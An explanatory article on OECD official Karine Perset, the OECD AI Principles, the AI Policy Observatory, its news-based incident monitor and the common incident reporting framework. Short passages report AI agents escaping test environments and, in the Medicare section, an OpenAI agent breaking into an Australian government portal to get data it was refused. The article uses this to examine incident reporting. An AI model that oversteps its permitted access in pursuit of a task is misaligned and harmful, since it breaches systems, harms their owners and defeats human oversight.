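# Karine Perset and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, incident monitor and Hiroshima reporting

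## Perset's role, the OECD AI Principles and the Observatory

Karine Perset is a Franco-American policy official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body of 38 member countries. She is deputy head of its Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies (the Division), the staff unit responsible for AI policy. She has run the OECD.AI Policy Observatory (the Observatory), an online platform for AI policies, data, tools and expert work, since its early years.

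Perset's work matters to AI risk policy mainly for the evidence it produces. Governments have few shared sources of information on the harm AI systems cause, or on what the companies building them do to prevent it. The OECD runs two: a monitor that finds AI incidents in news reports, and a questionnaire in which companies describe how they manage risk under a voluntary code of the G7 group of large industrial democracies. Perset also led the drafting of the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. All of this work builds on principles and definitions that governments negotiated at the OECD from 2018 onwards.

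### Career and present post

Perset came to AI from science policy and internet governance. She was counsellor to the OECD's director for science, technology and industry, and then adviser to the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Governments advise ICANN on public policy through that committee. The OECD's biographies give the order of these two posts but no years.

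By 2021 Perset was an economist and policy analyst in the OECD's Division for Digital Economy Policy, where she administered the Observatory and managed its network of experts, according to that year's OECD speaker biography, *Karine Perset*. She later headed the division's AI Unit, according to the OECD's *Karine Perset* page for a meeting of digital ministers, apparently the one in December 2022. By 2024 AI had its own division and Perset was its acting head, according to the OECD's *Karine Laurence Perset* page for a summit that year. She still had that title in April 2025, according to her contributor page for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), *Karine Perset* (2025).

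Sara Rendtorff-Smith, previously chief policy adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, has headed the Division since January 2026, according to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith* profile. In November 2026 the OECD's *Karine Perset* profile listed Perset as deputy head. Some outside biographies, including the GRI Institute's *Karine Perset*, still list her as "Head". Her responsibilities may have changed less than her title. The OECD's description of what she oversees (the Observatory, the Global Partnership on AI, the expert network and a forum on emerging technologies) has the same wording in 2024 and 2026, but the OECD may simply not have updated it.

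### What the OECD can and cannot do

The OECD brings governments together, gathers comparable data about them and sets standards. It does not regulate companies and cannot inspect or fine AI developers.

The OECD's governing Council, made up of its member countries, can adopt two kinds of legal act. A Decision binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to follow it. The OECD AI Principles are a Recommendation, formally the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Even a Decision would bind only states, which would have to legislate before companies had any legal duty.

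Perset belongs to the secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, which does not vote. The decisions on the AI Principles were made by the committee of governments responsible for digital policy and by the OECD Council. In May 2018 the committee agreed to set up an expert group. More than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their work into a draft, approved it in March, and sent it to the Council, which adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019.

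Ordinary research papers follow a shorter version of the same route. *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies* (Perset, Reimsbach-Kounatze and colleagues, 2022) was a background paper for a ministerial meeting. Five staff members wrote it under the head of their division, and government delegates and the bodies that represent business and civil society at the OECD commented on it. The committee then approved and declassified it by written procedure. A secretariat official therefore cannot commit the OECD to a policy that its members oppose. But Perset is responsible for the first draft, has much of the say over which evidence goes into it, and runs the expert groups and databases from day to day. This gives her a good deal of influence on a subject as technical as AI, where many delegates depend on the staff for their facts.

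### The OECD AI Principles

The Principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They consist of five values-based principles, which apply to everyone with a stake in AI, and five recommendations to governments. Much of the first group concerns "AI actors", the OECD's term for those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate it. The five values-based principles are:

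- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
- Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. AI actors should respect all three, which takes in fairness and privacy. They should put safeguards in place, such as human oversight, and these should also cover misuse.
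- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone whom its output harms should have enough information to challenge it.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions.
- Accountability. AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every phase of the lifecycle.

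The OECD AI Principles recommend that governments invest in AI research and development; foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing infrastructure and shared knowledge; shape a policy environment that works across borders and allows controlled experiments; build skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and co-operate internationally. The recommendation on co-operation includes developing internationally comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment, which is the basis for much of the Observatory's work.

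The Recommendation also contains a definition of an AI system that has spread more widely than the principles. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and its outputs, which may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition adds that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The Council adopted this wording in November 2023, adding "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It also recognised that people or machines may supply the input and that some systems continue to change once in use.

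The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the OECD's definition almost unchanged, but moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence. The OECD says the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition. A shared definition saves a company that sells in several jurisdictions from having to work out separately in each one whether its product counts as AI. The definition also limits the OECD's incident work to events that involve an AI system.

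Ministers revised the Principles on 3 May 2024. The change most relevant to advanced AI is in the safety principle, which now says that mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The second condition covers a system that acts in ways its operators did not want, even if nobody has yet come to harm. Ministers also added provisions on misinformation, on intentional and unintentional misuse, on environmental sustainability and on responsible business conduct, which extends to a developer's suppliers and users. They expanded the text on traceability and risk management and moved it under accountability. The revision followed an OECD (2024) report to ministers, for which adherents had given their views on the main risks of advanced AI systems.

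The OECD presents the Principles' lack of legal force as an advantage. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the revision, argues that governments with different legal systems and capacities can each apply the Principles at a pace they can manage, while shared definitions keep their rules from conflicting. The post also says that the Principles address tangible risks, such as cyberattacks, misuse and privacy breaches, and that the OECD's horizon-scanning work covers more hypothetical scenarios.

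So many governments would probably not have accepted a binding text on AI in 2019, or revised one within five years. The drawback of a non-binding text is that compliance is very difficult to judge. Duties apply "as appropriate", where "technically feasible" or in line with the state of the art, and nothing in the Recommendation penalises a government that adheres and then does little. The formal check is a report to the Council, due within five years of the latest revision and at least once every ten years after that, which is a slow schedule for AI.

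The OECD's count of adherents looks out of date. Its overview page gives 47, including the European Union, the same number it published in May 2024, but Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of adherents from outside the OECD at ten, which makes 48 when added to the 38 members. The Principles also have a wider, looser reach through the G20. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. The G20 includes China, which is not an OECD member.

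### The Observatory and the merger with GPAI

The OECD launched the Observatory in February 2020 to help governments put the Principles into practice. Its core is a database of national AI strategies, laws and initiatives, which now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, by the OECD's count. Governments and other contributors can add and update entries, which keeps the database large and reasonably current and makes it a good place to learn which policies exist. But an entry supplied by the ministry responsible for a policy is weak evidence of whether the policy works.

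The OECD has built several other services around the database. Live data pages chart AI trends with figures from outside partners. A catalogue collects tools and metrics for making AI systems trustworthy, and the incident monitor and the G7 questionnaire have their own pages. By mid-2026 the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page also directed officials to a new AI Policy Toolkit, with practical guidance and examples of policies from other countries. The blog follows current events. The OECD's December 2026 post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* starts from recent cases in which autonomous AI agents escaped their test environments.

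The OECD set up ONE AI, an informal advisory network of experts, at the same time as the Observatory. The network works through groups on particular subjects, and Perset's profile links her to five: computing capacity, incidents, risk and accountability, AI futures, and data and privacy. In 2022 the member governments created a formal counterpart, the Working Party on AI Governance, where government delegates discuss and steer the work.

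At a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) merged their AI work under the GPAI name. GPAI had begun in 2020 as an initiative of 15 founding members, hosted at the OECD but with its own programme. The merger gave countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Senegal, an equal footing with OECD members in GPAI. The merged partnership started with 44 countries. According to the OECD, Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries plus the European Union. China, home to several leading AI developers, is not a member.

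Governments remain in charge here too. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a Council of ministers and senior stakeholder representatives sets the direction. A Plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy outputs and decide on new members. Business, unions and civil society attend it as non-voting observers. The secretariat supports these bodies, and more than 500 experts contribute, some through centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo. A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show that it is active on responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus, so any member can block an applicant.

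### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index, the Observatory's most ambitious attempt at measurement so far, scores countries on how far they have carried out the Recommendation. The technical paper, OECD (2026), came out on 19 February 2026. The Index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments, and covers only OECD members. The OECD hopes to add other adherents and GPAI members as comparable data become available.

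The OECD built the Index in the same way as most composite indicators. The paper's foreword describes 28 AI-specific indicators, which OECD staff first harmonised across countries. Where a country had no figure for an indicator, they estimated one. They then converted the indicators to a common scale, weighted them and combined them into component scores from 0 to 1. Every step after harmonisation involves choices that can move a country up or down, so small gaps between countries are not very reliable. Comparisons over time also need care, because the OECD plans to update the Index every year and the indicators may change.

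The first results are interactive country profiles. According to the OECD's *AI Index* page, they are meant to show each country's relative strengths and gaps, and the Index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. Readers can still rank countries by their scores, which run from 0 to 1. The OECD reports that Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, used the scores in a speech on AI and the euro area economy in March 2026.

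The Index arrived later than planned. An earlier version of the OECD's *AI Index* page listed informing the 2024 review of the Principles among the Index's aims, but the first edition appeared 21 months after ministers adopted the revision. A larger limitation is that the Index's components follow only the recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, skills and international co-operation. None corresponds to the values-based principles on safety, transparency and accountability, which are the ones that apply to companies and their systems, so a country could score well while developers there released unsafe models.

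## What Perset has said about trustworthy AI and risk

Perset's interviews, talks and blog posts since 2020 are mostly about how governments can learn to manage AI. She rarely discusses how dangerous she thinks AI is. She has argued that countries need compatible safeguards because they face the same risks, that they need common evidence, and that they should test systems and rules in controlled experiments.

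In interviews Perset speaks as an OECD official and often says "we", so it is hard to tell her own opinions from the organisation's. Her signed posts on the AI Wonk, the Observatory's blog, carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. The OECD papers she has co-written are weaker evidence of what she thinks, since governments normally approve them before release. One is a 2025 paper on company risk reports by Perset and Fialho Esposito, *How are AI developers managing risks?*

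### Compatible safeguards

Perset argued for compatible AI safeguards in September 2025 on *The Road to Accountable AI*, a podcast by Wharton business school professor Kevin Werbach. According to Werbach's summary of the episode, she said that AI systems are spreading quickly through every sector and that the common algorithms powering them create shared risks. She concluded that countries need aligned safeguards and interoperable standards, and that without these they may repeat one another's mistakes. Interoperable rules can differ, but they must fit together well enough for a company or regulator to work across borders.

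She had made versions of this argument for years. In July 2020 she told the AI research firm Emerj that AI resembles tax and environmental policy. Systems with a local impact need local governance, she said, and "those that have a global impact will require global response" (quoted in Emerj's *The Principles of AI Governance*). On 6 December 2022 she spoke at the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. In her slides, *OECD & Trustworthy AI*, Perset (2022) called interoperable safeguards urgent, warned against both over- and under-regulation, and said the window for getting the balance right was "now".

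In a March 2024 TechCrunch interview, *Karine Perset helps governments understand AI*, Perset called interoperability "mission-critical". She cited the EU's AI Act, a US executive order, and bills in Brazil and Canada as examples of different approaches. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Canada's bill lapsed the same month.

The argument works best for technical flaws. If a widely used model leaks confidential data when someone phrases a request in a certain way, it will probably do so in both Lisbon and Seoul. The consequences vary much more, as Perset's own examples show. In *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*, an undated interview from before November 2021, she told the Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch technology assessment institute, that AI raises very different policy questions in a water treatment plant, a self-driving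 car, factory maintenance and a video recommender for children. Common algorithms are therefore a good reason for common tests and definitions, but a weaker one for common rules on use. Compatibility also leaves open how strict the rules should be, since governments could agree on compatible safeguards that are too weak.

The OECD's common definitions take a lot of negotiation. Perset told *TIME* in August 2026 that they "aren't perfect", and that most of the work is "getting 46 governments to understand the same thing the same way".

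### Common evidence

Perset told TechCrunch that all governments face the same questions about AI governance and that data about past incidents can help to prevent similar ones. On this reasoning, governments should pool what they know, because a country that learns of a failure elsewhere may avoid it at home. In the same interview, she listed tracking AI incidents among the most pressing issues in the field, alongside interoperable rules and closer work between policymakers and technologists.

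She described two kinds of shared evidence to Werbach: a global framework for reporting incidents, and a set of more than 250 indicators of countries' progress in AI, covering investment, research, infrastructure and workforce skills. Only the framework directly concerns harm. A government can use the indicators to see whether it is short of computing power or trained people.

Incident data helps only if future failures resemble earlier ones. That is a reasonable assumption for the harms Perset usually mentions, which occur often enough for patterns to emerge. She told TechCrunch that the OECD's incident monitor supports decisions on "real risks such as bias, discrimination, and social disruption". She also said it can track major cases of deepfakes and disinformation, though people would still need to get better at checking sources. The OECD had introduced her February 2022 podcast interview,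 *Know Thy AI*, with a similar list: unfairness, misinformation and invasion of privacy.

A second example from the TechCrunch interview fits the argument less well. Perset said that the advances in generative AI in late 2022 surprised many people, although some researchers had anticipated them. A record of earlier incidents would not have given governments much warning of that change. Her remedy was closer contact between policymakers, developers and researchers, which is a way to bring forecasts and expert judgement into policy before incidents occur.

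### Policy experiments

In the Rathenau Instituut interview, Perset said it is hard to write rules for a young technology. AI changes quickly, and strict rules can hold back innovations that would make it safer, such as tools for detecting bias. Governments also have to provide legal certainty, which is hard to do while staying flexible. She concluded that they should "move slowly" on regulation and use experiments to create controlled, transparent environments for testing AI systems. Governments could run these in "start-up mode", deploying an experiment, evaluating and modifying it, then scaling it up or down or abandoning it.

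Perset returned to the subject in *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, a post she wrote with Pietikäinen, dated 18 March 2026. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator temporarily supervises the testing of a new product, often after relaxing some of the usual rules. The post followed a November 2025 OECD webinar that she and Pietikäinen moderated, where officials from seven countries compared their experience.

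Its best example is a pilot in Singapore, where 17 organisations from nine countries that were deploying AI worked with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. A regulator that read only the company's results from tests in English would have missed the fault. Spain used its sandbox to turn the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into practical steps. In December 2025, its AI supervisor published guidance based on the sandbox pilot.

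Perset and Pietikäinen are fairly open about the drawbacks of sandboxes. Regulators often lack the technical staff to supervise complex systems, and companies may look for the most permissive country. Strict safety requirements can deter smaller firms, as Korea found. Even experienced countries struggle to turn the results into better rules, and without clear measures of impact, a sandbox may have no wider effect. They also see less benefit where risks are low or the rules are already well established.

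The examples show that supervised testing can find faults before a wider release. There is less evidence that sandboxes lead to better law, and most of the accounts come from governments that run sandboxes. The cases also involve fairly ordinary applications in health care, finance and customer service. The post leaves open how public bodies could acquire the expertise to supervise sandboxes for frontier AI, the most capable systems.

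### Advanced AI, binding rules and slowing down

In her clearest remark on advanced AI, Perset told *TIME* that developers and users must be accountable for whether a system works and whether it respects all the OECD AI Principles. "The more capable and autonomous these systems become, the more rests on that," she said. The profile also mentions minimising AI's "risks to humanity", but that phrase is the journalist's.

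*Turning AI ambition into action*, the OECD's post on India's AI summit in February 2026, apparently by Audrey Plonk, Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Perset, also notes that large technology firms are building increasingly autonomous agents. It connects the spread of such systems to the OECD's work on incidents and hazards, and presents this without alarm, as a matter of putting AI into practice.

Perset told the Rathenau Instituut that governance should become stricter as risk rises. She said a voluntary ethical code without hard enforcement may be enough when risk is low, but governments will need to demand more of companies when it is higher, through standards with "clear disclosure and compliance mechanisms". Her position leaves room for binding law, though she did not say which systems count as higher-risk or whether any should be banned.

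Much of what she has promoted since then is voluntary or only lightly enforced. In 2024 she told TechCrunch about OECD guidelines on responsible business conduct, which the organisation was adapting for AI. The guidelines let people harmed by an AI system complain to a national contact point, a government-appointed office that mediates but is not a court. In *G7 AI transparency reporting* (September 2025), Plonk and Perset described voluntary company reports as a complement to regulation, and she did not oppose binding law in either case.

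In the published texts of these interviews, talks and posts, Perset says nothing about losing control of AI systems or slowing AI development. Her private views on both are unknown. OECD staff serve governments that disagree about these issues, which is enough reason for an official to avoid discussing them in public.

### Acting without reliable probabilities

The OECD blog's December 2026 post on managing AI risks under uncertainty somewhat complicates the case for evidence-led policy. In it, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, writing in their own names, note that recent escapes from test environments by agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google have added to the debate about whether AI development should slow down. They do not settle that debate, but ask how governments can manage risks when they cannot reliably predict how likely, how soon or how severe the harm will be.

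Conventional risk assessment requires estimates of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. The authors argue that nobody can estimate either with confidence for many emerging AI risks, because there is little history to go on, models change quickly, and a system's behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict its behaviour in use. They give the example of cyberattacks, where governments may know that advanced AI can help with certain tasks without knowing how many more attacks will follow or how damaging they will be. Companies also know more than governments do. Conclusive data may therefore arrive too late to prevent harm.

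Businesses are adopting AI quickly. The share of firms using it rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures the authors cite. The authors want governments to act now without relying on good forecasts, by reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to change course. For instance, a hospital that can still treat patients when its software fails is safer whatever the probability of an attack.

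This conflicts with Perset's scheme of stricter governance for higher risk. She supported it by quoting Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the UK's House of Lords and of the OECD's expert network, who said that a risk-based approach requires being able to "calibrate the risk". If Régis and colleagues are right, governments cannot do this in some of the most important cases, so they need a default for uncertain risks. Treating such risks as low until incidents accumulate leaves the public exposed, but treating them as high may burden many systems that turn out to be harmless.

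They also differ on timing. Perset's advice to move slowly assumes that governments can correct a mistake once they see it. That is often true of a biased hiring tool, because a regulator can withdraw it and at least partly compensate its victims, but it is much less plausible for a very large or irreversible harm. The common algorithms she describes add to the problem, because the same fault could appear in many countries at once, before any of them had time to learn from another. Her advice may not reflect her position today, since it dates from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and by the end of 2022 she was calling compatible safeguards urgent.

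The two approaches have more in common in how they use evidence once it exists. The Singapore chatbot needed fixing as soon as one tester found the leak, without any estimate of how often customers would write in Mandarin. Incident reports can expose weak points in the same way, and promptly warning other countries can limit how far a harm spreads. Perset's experiments also fit the advice to keep policy adaptable, since governments can modify or abandon them. They help less with systems that behave differently after release, so monitoring has to continue after the test ends.

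Governments can combine early action with later learning in several ways, one of which is to set red lines, or limits that rule out AI uses or behaviour they consider unacceptable. The Future Society, a non-profit, argues in its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) that incident monitoring can supply the evidence to identify, refine and enforce red lines. A government could, for example, prohibit developers from running agents that can copy themselves onto outside computers, then adjust the rule as reports of near misses came in. It would have to base the first version on expert judgement, because it would not yet have many incidents to learn from.

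## How the OECD defines, detects and records AI incidents

Perset wants governments to pool evidence about AI failures, which they can do only if they agree on what to count. The OECD set up an expert group on this question in January 2023 and published definitions in May 2024 in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The OECD's news monitor and reporting framework both use these definitions.

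### Incidents and hazards

A single event or a series of events counts as an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people, or harm to their health;
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws meant to protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
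- damage to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. It is an incident if a self-driving car misreads a signal and hits a cyclist, but a hazard if the car makes the same mistake at an empty junction.

The definition of an incident is broad and sets no minimum size. "Use" covers a fraudster's use of a system that works properly, and "indirectly" covers cases where a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic tool. The definition of a hazard is harder to apply, because almost any AI system could plausibly harm someone. The OECD lets governments decide which incidents and hazards to address, but anyone who builds a database has to choose which ones to record.

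### How AIM turns news into records

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD launched as a beta version in 2023, applies the definitions to the news with very little human involvement. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in September 2025, the process runs daily in five steps:

1. AIM retrieves news events from Event Registry, a commercial platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. It takes only events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".
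2. Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using Event Registry's summaries. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, removes those that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest.
3. The models then classify each article about an event, this time from its content, and the event takes the most common label. If AIM first labelled an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, AIM treats the event as unrelated.
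4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and metadata such as harm type, severity, country and affected groups. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. AIM converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten most similar summaries already in the database. If o3-mini judges that the new event belongs with one of them, AIM merges the two. Otherwise it creates a new entry.

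The vote in the third step corrects for poor summaries, but it can count ten newspapers' reprints of one agency story as ten votes. AIM processes events that are one to four days old and collects articles about each for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event, so a long court case could produce several entries.

The labels vary in accuracy. On 29 June 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gave the label "hazard" to a camera system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools spot people in difficulty. The machine-written explanation was that the system "could plausibly lead to preventing harm", which is the opposite of what the definition requires. An app built by Mexican students to predict forest fires received the same label for much the same reason.

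The OECD seems to have changed how it sorts entries since then. By 10 November, the explanations on its front page also mentioned a "Beneficial Use" category, which should keep out lifeguard cameras. Other problems remained. The explanation under one entry classified it as a hazard because no harm had occurred yet, even though the entry summarised a warning from Hyderabad's police commissioner that hackers were using AI agents and causing significant financial fraud.

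It is also unclear how many incidents and hazards AIM finds. The methodology page gives two daily figures, around 10 (from about 1,000 AI events) and an average of 30, and does not explain the difference. The total on the front page rose from about 16,133 on 29 June 2026 to about 18,935 on 10 November, or roughly 21 a day. Merging and the OECD's reprocessing of older entries could affect this net figure.

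### What the counts measure

AIM counts every entry equally, however serious, so its total is a poor measure of how much harm AI is doing. In late June the entries included the death of a 13-year-old Canadian girl after social media algorithms repeatedly showed her content about self-harm, and a warning from the Bank for International Settlements about a bubble in AI investment.

The trend is easy to misread as well. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page refers to an "exponential increase" in incidents. On AIM's front page, in both June and November 2026, the OECD noted that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have gone down as a share of all AI news. In January 2026 the monitor's developers had called the share stable. Counts can rise while the share falls, as these invented figures show:

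| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI news events | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Incidents and hazards among them | 500 | 900 |
| Share of AI news | 5% | 3% |

The number of incidents and hazards has grown by 80%, while AI news has tripled. Much of that news could be about stock prices, product launches or elections, so a stock market boom could lower the proportion of AI news that covers incidents and hazards without any system becoming safer.

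Neither figure measures harm per use of AI. The same news figures are consistent with a falling or a rising rate, depending on how much use grew. Suppose people used AI systems 100 million times in the first year. If use then tripled, reported cases fell from 5 to 3 per million uses. If use rose only to 120 million, they increased to 7.5 per million. Calculating the true rate would require data on use, which AI companies hold, and an estimate of the cases that never reach the press.

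The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper from February 2026. It sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, on subjects including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some themes gained share, some came and went, and some declined. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a surge in stories about deepfakes lowers the share of every other theme. A theme whose share is falling may therefore have as many cases as before, or more. The paper is most useful as a guide to what the public and politicians are hearing about.

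### The common reporting framework

AIM can record only what journalists report. The common reporting framework is the OECD's list of what an incident report should contain, whoever submits it. Perset led the drafting with Aranda and Rispal, and the OECD published it in March 2025 as *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They argue that countries should agree on a format before they set up national reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly.

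The drafters started from four existing schemes: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, AIM, and the independent AI Incident Database. These yielded 88 candidate items, which the drafters cut to 29. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four schemes and added 19 that they considered essential and that the first 10 did not cover, such as details of the person reporting and a figure for the harm.

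About two-thirds of the list therefore rests on the judgement of the drafters and the experts and delegates who advised them. Even the three-out-of-four rule is less neutral than it looks, because three of the schemes are the OECD's own and AIM's categories follow its classification framework. This is a reasonable way to write a form, but it does not show that these 29 items are the most useful for preventing future failures.

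Seven of the framework's 29 items are mandatory, and a national regulator can make more items mandatory. Many items have fixed answers to choose from, which makes reports easier to compare. The framework sets the content of a report but not the form people fill in.

### The Medicare portal breach

A case from Australia shows how the mandatory items work. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in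 the Australian parliament.

OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or deleted data. A report with only the mandatory items might look like this:

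| Mandatory item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare statistics portal |
| Description | An internal agent researching medical spending exploited a flaw in the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. |
| AI system's link to the incident | Direct cause; possibly also human error by the developer |
| Submitter | Member of OpenAI's security team, affiliated to the developer |
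| Supporting material | OpenAI's email to Services Australia |
| Severity | Incident, or arguably serious hazard |
| Harm type | Public interest/critical infrastructure; reputational |

Two of these entries are debatable. The framework describes a "direct cause" as a malfunction or erroneous output, such as a car misreading a road signal. An agent that pursues its assigned task by breaking into a server does not fit that description very well. None of the other standard categories fits better, but the form lets the submitter add one.

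Severity is even harder to classify, on a scale of five levels from hazard to disaster. As far as the published evidence shows, nobody was hurt and the health system kept running, so on a strict reading of the four harms the breach may be only a hazard. AIM labels it an incident because unauthorised access is a violation of security and "potentially a breach of legal obligations". But the OECD's definition covers only obligations that protect certain rights. Two careful people could choose different levels, which is a problem for a framework meant to make reports comparable.

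The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are all optional, even though the country passed the three-out-of-four test. In this case the title supplies most of them, but an analyst who wants to count one company's failures or compare countries needs them as separate fields. The argument for leaving them optional is that victims often do not know which model harmed them, and a long list of compulsory questions would deter some people from reporting. That argument is weaker when the person reporting works for the developer.

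### What a news monitor misses

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly disclosed the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. He said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were also potentially compromised.

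Most of the delay came before the government knew about the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

AIM could not have recorded the breach before it was in the news, and might never have recorded it if OpenAI's review had overlooked that run. One AIM entry about the breach is dated 10 November because it comes from coverage of Albanese's plan for an AI regulator, so a chart based on that entry would put a June event in November.

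The OECD acknowledges these limits. In its post on AIM's launch, it called media reports "only the tip of the iceberg". It does not verify the articles, warns of errors and omissions, and describes AIM as "not the final product". It has also adopted a more modest label for the monitor. In June 2026 the OECD described AIM on the front page as a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources", but by November it was using "media discourse monitor". Both versions were still in beta.

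Even with better access to the facts, reporting rules can be too narrow. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response to ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. The exercise led them to criticise laws that require confirmed harm before a company has to report. Under California's SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, but a developer that detects the theft can't see what the thieves do next. By contrast, international health rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

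Gomez and colleagues tested only ten cases, using criteria they had designed, and other assessors might have judged some of the cases differently. But the Medicare breach supports their argument. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling the Australian government, and since it had found no sign of access to personal data, a duty to report only confirmed harm might not have applied.

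They direct this criticism at SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The OECD's definitions are better on this point because the hazard category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. But AIM relies on press reports to find hazards, and the developers who see them first have the least incentive to report them.

Some harms have no start date and no single victim, so they are not really events. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. AIM could record a news story about the figure, but only as a single entry, like the forest-fire app. They suggest that regulators track such harms as banks track fraud losses, and step in when the rate moves outside an agreed range. That would need common categories and continuous data from several developers, and neither exists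 yet.

### Human review and other sources

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, also relies heavily on the news, but people review each incident before adding it. It covers harms and near harms, and anyone can submit a report. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, just over one a day. AIM was adding about 21 a day later that year, though the two projects do not count quite the same things.

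Human editors can also go back and add older incidents. Many of those 109 were events that earlier searches had missed, including some from Balkan and other south-eastern European media. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed a new entry on a knife attack on three children in Zurich in October 2024, after the indictment revealed that the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning. AIM might pick up coverage of the trial, but its four-day window is poorly suited to linking that coverage to an attack two years earlier. The smaller database is probably the better place to start for a government that wants to understand how particular failures happen, while AIM is more useful for a quick view across many countries and languages.

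The OECD has long planned to add sources other than news reports to AIM. The 2025 framework paper described plans for open submissions, which would also test the 29 items in practice. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing the submission process, and it listed court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities as further sources to add. In November 2026 AIM's front page still credited its data to Event Registry, which suggests that the OECD had added neither submissions nor official decisions.

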